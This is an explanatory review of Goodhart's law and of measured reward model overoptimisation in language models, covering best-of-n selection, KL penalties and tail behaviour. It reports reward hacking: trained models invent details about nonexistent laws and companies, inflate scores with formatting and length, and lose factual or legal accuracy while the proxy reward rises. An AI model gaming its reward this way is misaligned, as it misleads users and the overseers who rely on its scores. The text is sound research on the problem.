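The leaked-paper exam could belong to more than one category. If weak students bought the paper, the case is adversarial. If a printer accidentally sent it to a class of weak students, nobody set out to exploit the exam, and the case looks extremal, because high scores relate to knowledge differently than ordinary scores do. Average knowledge at each cut-off is the same either way. The category matters more for the remedy, since a university can deter students from buying the paper but can't deter accidents.

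In reply to *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, Manheim argues that every failure involving several agents is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. Similarly, *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) argues that the taxonomy mixes the mechanisms of failure with the processes that trigger them, and the paper treats the two separately.

Mateusz's *Goodhart typology via structure, function, and randomness* sorts failures by whether the optimiser was wrong about which things affect which, how strongly they do so, or how much is left to chance. Causal effects come from the first kind of mistake, and extremal effects are a special case of the second. Mistakes about chance are fairly mild when chance only adds to the result. For example, a farmer who misjudges the weather will still choose the right seed if good weather adds the same amount to every crop. This scheme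 identifies what to find out before acting, but it doesn't predict the size of the loss either.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the categories tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal and then adversarial. Adversaries come last partly because they have reason to behave well until testing is over, and partly because a weak optimiser is unlikely to produce any. A proxy that has worked well under mild pressure may therefore have faced only regressional and causal effects, which usually do the least harm. But the order is rough, and adversarial effects can appear early. Cobra breeders needed only a cash reward, and students can buy an exam paper the first time a university uses it.

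## What has been measured in language models trained on learned rewards

Companies that build chatbots want good answers, but nobody can write down a formula for one. They therefore show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second language model to predict the choice. This second model, the reward model, reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score s. In the usual version, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

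1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)),

and training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. The score is the proxy M, and the goal G is how good the answer really is.

Developers can raise the score in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to each prompt and the developers keep the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, they change the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original model is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

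The most detailed recent experiment is *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which trained small open models against learned rewards. The goal rose well above its starting level and then stalled while the proxy kept rising. In other experiments from 2025 and 2026, the goal fell after reaching a peak, and in one it ended far below its starting level. Most of these experiments use a method from 2022.

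### The 2022 experiments and their two curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the OpenAI researchers Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges, because human judgements are expensive. This 6-billion-parameter "gold" model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those choices. The smaller model's score was the proxy and the gold score was the goal, on a scale where the original language model averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

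One prompt in the experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one the proxy scored highest was a sponge, the correct answer, with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model therefore makes errors too, and the experiments measure only how far a small model departs from a large one.

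Averaged over many prompts, the goal rose and then fell. Two curves fitted the results, both written in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b, constants that depend on the reward model.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·ln d) |
| Slope | a − 2b·d | a − b − b·ln d |
| Peak, where the slope is zero | d = a/2b | d = e^(a/b − 1) |
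| Height of the peak | a²/4b | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Return to the starting level | d = a/b | d = e^(a/b) |
| KL at the return, relative to KL at the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

The ratios in the last row hold for any a and b. In best-of-n, reaching four times the KL divergence takes far more than four times as many answers, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. If the goal peaks at n = 1,000, the curve returns to its starting level at about 50 billion answers per prompt. The experiments stopped at 60,000, so the goal could have returned to its starting level within that range only if it peaked at n of about 32 or less.

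The researchers tested the fall from the peak by choosing the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then collecting data up to 60,000, which the curve predicted. They do not say whether any run ended below the original model. They say that the b term leads to an unlimited loss in the limit of optimisation, but this is an extrapolation and cannot hold literally for best-of-n. There are finitely many answers of limited length, so as n grows, selection settles on the answer that the proxy scores highest, and that answer has a fixed gold score. The researchers also note that the reinforcement learning curve fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

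Later data do not settle which curve is right. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences to stand in for the goal. The reinforcement learning curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. On the two curves, the goal score returns to its starting level at quite different points.

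The 2022 experiments also varied the set-up:

- Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the goal fell more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.
- A larger language model (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion) gained less from optimisation, but its goal peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
- A KL penalty raised the proxy at a given KL divergence but left the goal unchanged. It worked like stopping early.

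The paper also discusses training a fresh reward model during optimisation. If k reward models each cover an equal share of the distance d, and a and b stay the same, the fitted curve peaks at k times the height and k times the distance. Wang and colleagues cite later work in which further rounds brought diminishing gains.

### Experiments on current models

Wang and colleagues trained two language models, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion, against each of two reward models from the same families. The gold score was the average of two reward models with 8 billion parameters. At the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the proxy's gain had no matching gain in the gold score, so the gold score ended above its starting level in all four pairings. For the Qwen model with the Qwen proxy, it rose from about 0.5 to 1.67 standard deviations above the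 average of the original models. Judge models from another family preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 67% of the time.

The gold score never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. They credit the KL penalty, and a run with a weaker penalty did show a larger fall than runs with stronger ones (0.067 against at most 0.007). But the trained models were 112 to 261 nats from the originals, so the penalty had hardly kept them close. An apparent stall can also be the flat region around a peak. On the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning, going 20% past the peak in d loses only 2% of the gain, and going 50% past it loses 11%. In the one run they describe closely, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600, so it is hard to tell a lasting stall from the start of a slow fall. With best-of-n, the gold score did not fall at any n up to 256.

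The picture changes when correct answers stand in for the goal. They asked the models 300 factual questions before and after training.

| Language model and proxy | Correct before | Correct after | Unanswered before | Unanswered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Qwen proxy | 41% | 35% | 10% | 10% |
| Llama, Qwen proxy | 35% | 30% | 21% | 10% |
| Qwen, Llama proxy | 41% | 21% | 10% | 67% |
| Llama, Llama proxy | 35% | 2% | 21% | 98% |

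By this measure, all four ended below their starting level while their gold scores rose. Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident detail, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and companies in at least 97% of tests. The Llama proxy gave high scores to signs of diligence, and models trained on it told users how to look up the answer. The gold score, measured on general instructions, barely reflected these behaviours.

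*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an even larger loss in a legal reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. The proxy reward rose, and the model's answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal phrasing. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly.

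Optimising a proxy can raise the gold score further when the proxy was trained on more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 method with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192, and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons (C). The highest gold score at any n grew roughly as √(ln C), so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before. For the smallest proxies, ln C fitted almost equally well.

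They also derive a limit on the gain from an idealised model, in which the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{KL, ln(1 + 2pC)}).

Here p is the chance that a given answer suits a given prompt. The KL part holds because a model that stays close to the original cannot concentrate on rare, excellent answers. The data part holds because C comparisons cover at most 2C answers, only a fraction p of which suit a particular prompt. Beyond a KL divergence of about ln(pC), more optimisation cannot help. Ten times as much data raises this limit by only about 2.3 nats.

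In the idealised model, the gold score stalls but does not fall. The proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected gold score given the comparisons, so the expected gold score always equals the expected proxy and never falls as the proxy rises. A fall requires a reward model that departs from this ideal. The experiments do not show how large such falls are, because they report results only for the best n.

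Wang and colleagues also found that more data helped. At n = 64, the share of the proxy's gain not matched by a gain in the gold score fell from 42% with 5,000 pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

### Selecting answers at the time of use

Best-of-n needs no training, so a developer can apply it to every answer a user sees, and several recent experiments have tested what happens as n increases. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and found that the gold score rose and then fell with n for some of their reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as the goal. Accuracy rose and then fell as n grew under ordinary best-of-n, but kept improving under a more cautious selection rule. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering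 Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in robots, where a larger n increasingly favours actions with over-optimistic scores. It also reports that choosing at random among high-scoring actions helps only modestly.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the expected goal under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. They use it to find the best n from a sample of answers with known gold scores. The theorem as printed covers any bounded goal, but it is false for some. Suppose that answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles by proxy and those in the top 0.1% are good, and all others are worthless. Best-of-n then produces a good answer 40% of the time at n = 1, 61% at n = 3, 5% at n = 45 and 63% at n = 1,000. The theorem needs the added assumption that the average goal changes direction at most once as the proxy's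 percentile rises. Without it, a developer who finds one peak may have missed a higher one.

The table gives the stand-in for the goal in each of the main experiments and what happened to it.

| Experiment | Proxy | Stand-in for the goal | What the goal did | Below the starting level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | Reward models, 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Reward model, 6 billion | Rose, then fell | Not stated |
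| Khalaf and colleagues | Reward models, 44 million | Reward model trained on human choices | Rose, then fell in some runs | Not stated in the main text |
| Aouad and colleagues | Reward models, 0.6 to 4 billion | Reward model, 70 billion | Rose to a peak; later values not reported in the main text | Not stated in the main text |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward models, 1 to 2 billion | Two reward models, 8 billion each | Rose, then stalled | No |
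| Wang and colleagues | The same | Correct answers to factual questions | Fell | Yes, in all four pairings |
| *Better Call Reward* | Proxy reward for legal answers | Correct answers | Fell | Yes, by 43 points |

Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward fell in 19.3% of their results from small environments, but the language model experiments are too few and too varied for a similar count. The two clear losses below the starting level come from tests with right and wrong answers. A gold reward model may share errors with the proxies trained on its labels, in which case it would understate the harm.

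Wang and colleagues also tested remedies on the Qwen model with the Qwen proxy. With no remedy, the judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 67% of the time. Checking a random 20% of answers against the gold model during training and penalising the overrated ones raised this to 71%, and training on the gold score throughout gave 76%. Checking only 2%, with a penalty ten times as large, gave 67%. Two popular remedies lowered the figure, to 60% for a penalty on length and 61% for using the lower of two proxies' scores.

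### When a KL penalty protects the goal

Developers usually train a model to maximise the expected proxy minus w times the KL divergence, where w sets the strength of the penalty. The best model for this objective multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by e^(M/w) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Because the proxy M is the goal G plus an error ξ, the multiplier splits into e^(G/w) and e^(ξ/w). If the error is independent of the goal, the second factor affects only the errors, so the goal has the same distribution as it would under a perfect proxy. Weakening the penalty then always raises the expected goal. Kwa and colleagues prove that the expected goal rises without limit as the penalty weakens if the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed and the goal has no maximum.

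When the goal and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed, the gain in the goal is √2·ρ·d standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. This is the 2022 curve with a = √2·ρ and b = 0, so the gain rises linearly with d and has no peak. Independent, light-tailed error can therefore explain a small a, but a nonzero b must have another cause.

The argument fails when the error is heavy-tailed, because the average of e^(ξ/w) is then infinite and no best model exists. Kwa's 2024 post showed that in this case a model can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence. The table gives the smallest KL divergence that raises the average error by 10 units.

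| Distribution of the error | KL divergence needed |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 50 nats |
| Exponential, average 1 | 7.6 nats |
| Power law, above x with probability 1/x³ | As close to zero as one likes |

In the power-law case, one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000, and the average error of those answers is 1,500. A model that gives them a total probability of 0.7% raises its average proxy score by about 10 units and moves only 0.1 nats from the original model. If it favours answers with errors above a million instead, the same gain takes only 0.0002 nats. If the goal is normally distributed, a change of 0.0002 nats can shift its average by at most 0.02 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome, a large rise in the proxy with almost no change in the goal, catastrophic.

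Developers could rule out such models by capping the score, since a capped score has no heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can distort the goal. For example, profits from trading shares are heavy-tailed, and capped rewards would give a trading system no incentive to pursue its largest gains or avoid its largest losses.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two open reward models have heavy tails. One model had 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, had 7 billion. Both scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (words or pieces of words), and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The researchers compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how heavy a tail is. The smaller model's scores on random strings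 looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the chat model's texts. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the paper also used a search method designed for attacking chatbots to find strings that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model's probability of writing it was about e^(−1340). A model that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original, and its average score would rise by only 0.02. (The paper gives 0.026, but 1% of the difference between the two scores is 0.019.) Selecting good ordinary answers would raise the average score far more for the same KL divergence.

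The evidence favours light tails, but it covers only part of the relevant range. A sample of 16,000 texts reaches about as far into the tail as best-of-16,000 selection, which is 8.7 nats from the original model, whereas the models that Wang and colleagues trained were more than 100 nats from their originals. The measurements are also of the score rather than the error, which is what the theorems concern. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual, though possible, for a light-tailed score to contain a heavy-tailed error.

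### Why the goal falls when the tails look light

Light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal would not normally make performance on the goal peak and then fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* attributes the fall to distribution shift, meaning that optimisation reaches answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

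There is now direct evidence that the proxy's error depends on the gold score. Wang and colleagues compared invented answers about nonexistent things with honest admissions of uncertainty. In the original models' outputs, the invented answers had gold scores 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations lower, but Qwen proxy scores 0.46 to 0.73 higher. The error was therefore more than 1.5 standard deviations larger on the worse answers. Some of this difference comes from putting both scores on the same scale. With a correlation of 0.71 between them, the error must grow by 0.29 on average for each standard deviation that the gold score drops, which accounts for only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations of the difference.

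Dependence matters most when the proxy gives bad answers higher scores. Both proxies gave about the same score to answers that repeated a user's mistake as to answers that did not, although the gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for answers that repeated it. This flattery brought no extra reward, so training did not make it more common. Invention did bring extra reward under the Qwen proxy, and it spread to almost every answer.

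The goal can peak and then fall only if the dependence between the goal and the error appears or strengthens at high scores, unlike the uniform dependence in the jointly normal case. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) studies this with proxies that rank answers correctly except for the best c%, whose order they reverse. Performance looks acceptable at small KL divergence and then drops sharply. In the limit, the proxy's top-ranked answer is at the (100 − c)th percentile, so reversing the top 5% does little harm. The goal would fall below its starting level only if the proxy reversed more than half the ranking.

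Proxies with the same worst error can lead to different outcomes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies in a small mathematical example, where neither overrates any output by more than 0.9. The score on the true goal starts at 0.31. With the proxy that overrates rare outputs, it rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. With the proxy that overrates an output that is already common, it ends at 0.04 under one form of optimisation.

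Distribution shift is one way dependence can appear only at high scores, so the two explanations overlap. The clearest signs of it come from reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues removed headings and lists from answers, then scored them again. In the Qwen model trained on the Qwen proxy, this formatting accounted for 35% of the unmatched proxy gain by the end of training. It accounted for none under best-of-n, which can only choose among answers the original model already writes. In another pairing, the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens. But best-of-n also produces falls in other experiments, where the shift can only be towards answers that are rare in the original model.

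The choice of scale also explains part of the tension. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so replacing every score with its logarithm changes no decision. In the exam with power-law luck, the logarithm of the marks has a light tail, but strict selection on it brings the average knowledge of those selected back to what a lottery would give. Taking the logarithm turns a heavy-tailed error that is independent of the goal into a light-tailed error that depends on it. Best-of-n can therefore make the true goal fall even when the scores have light tails.

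*Whether or Where?* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring how true quality varies with the rank of the score, on a set of answers whose quality is known. This relationship is the same whatever scale the score uses, and developers can use it to decide how large an n is safe. The method requires a reliable measure of the goal for answers near the top of the ranking, where the proxy is most likely to be wrong.
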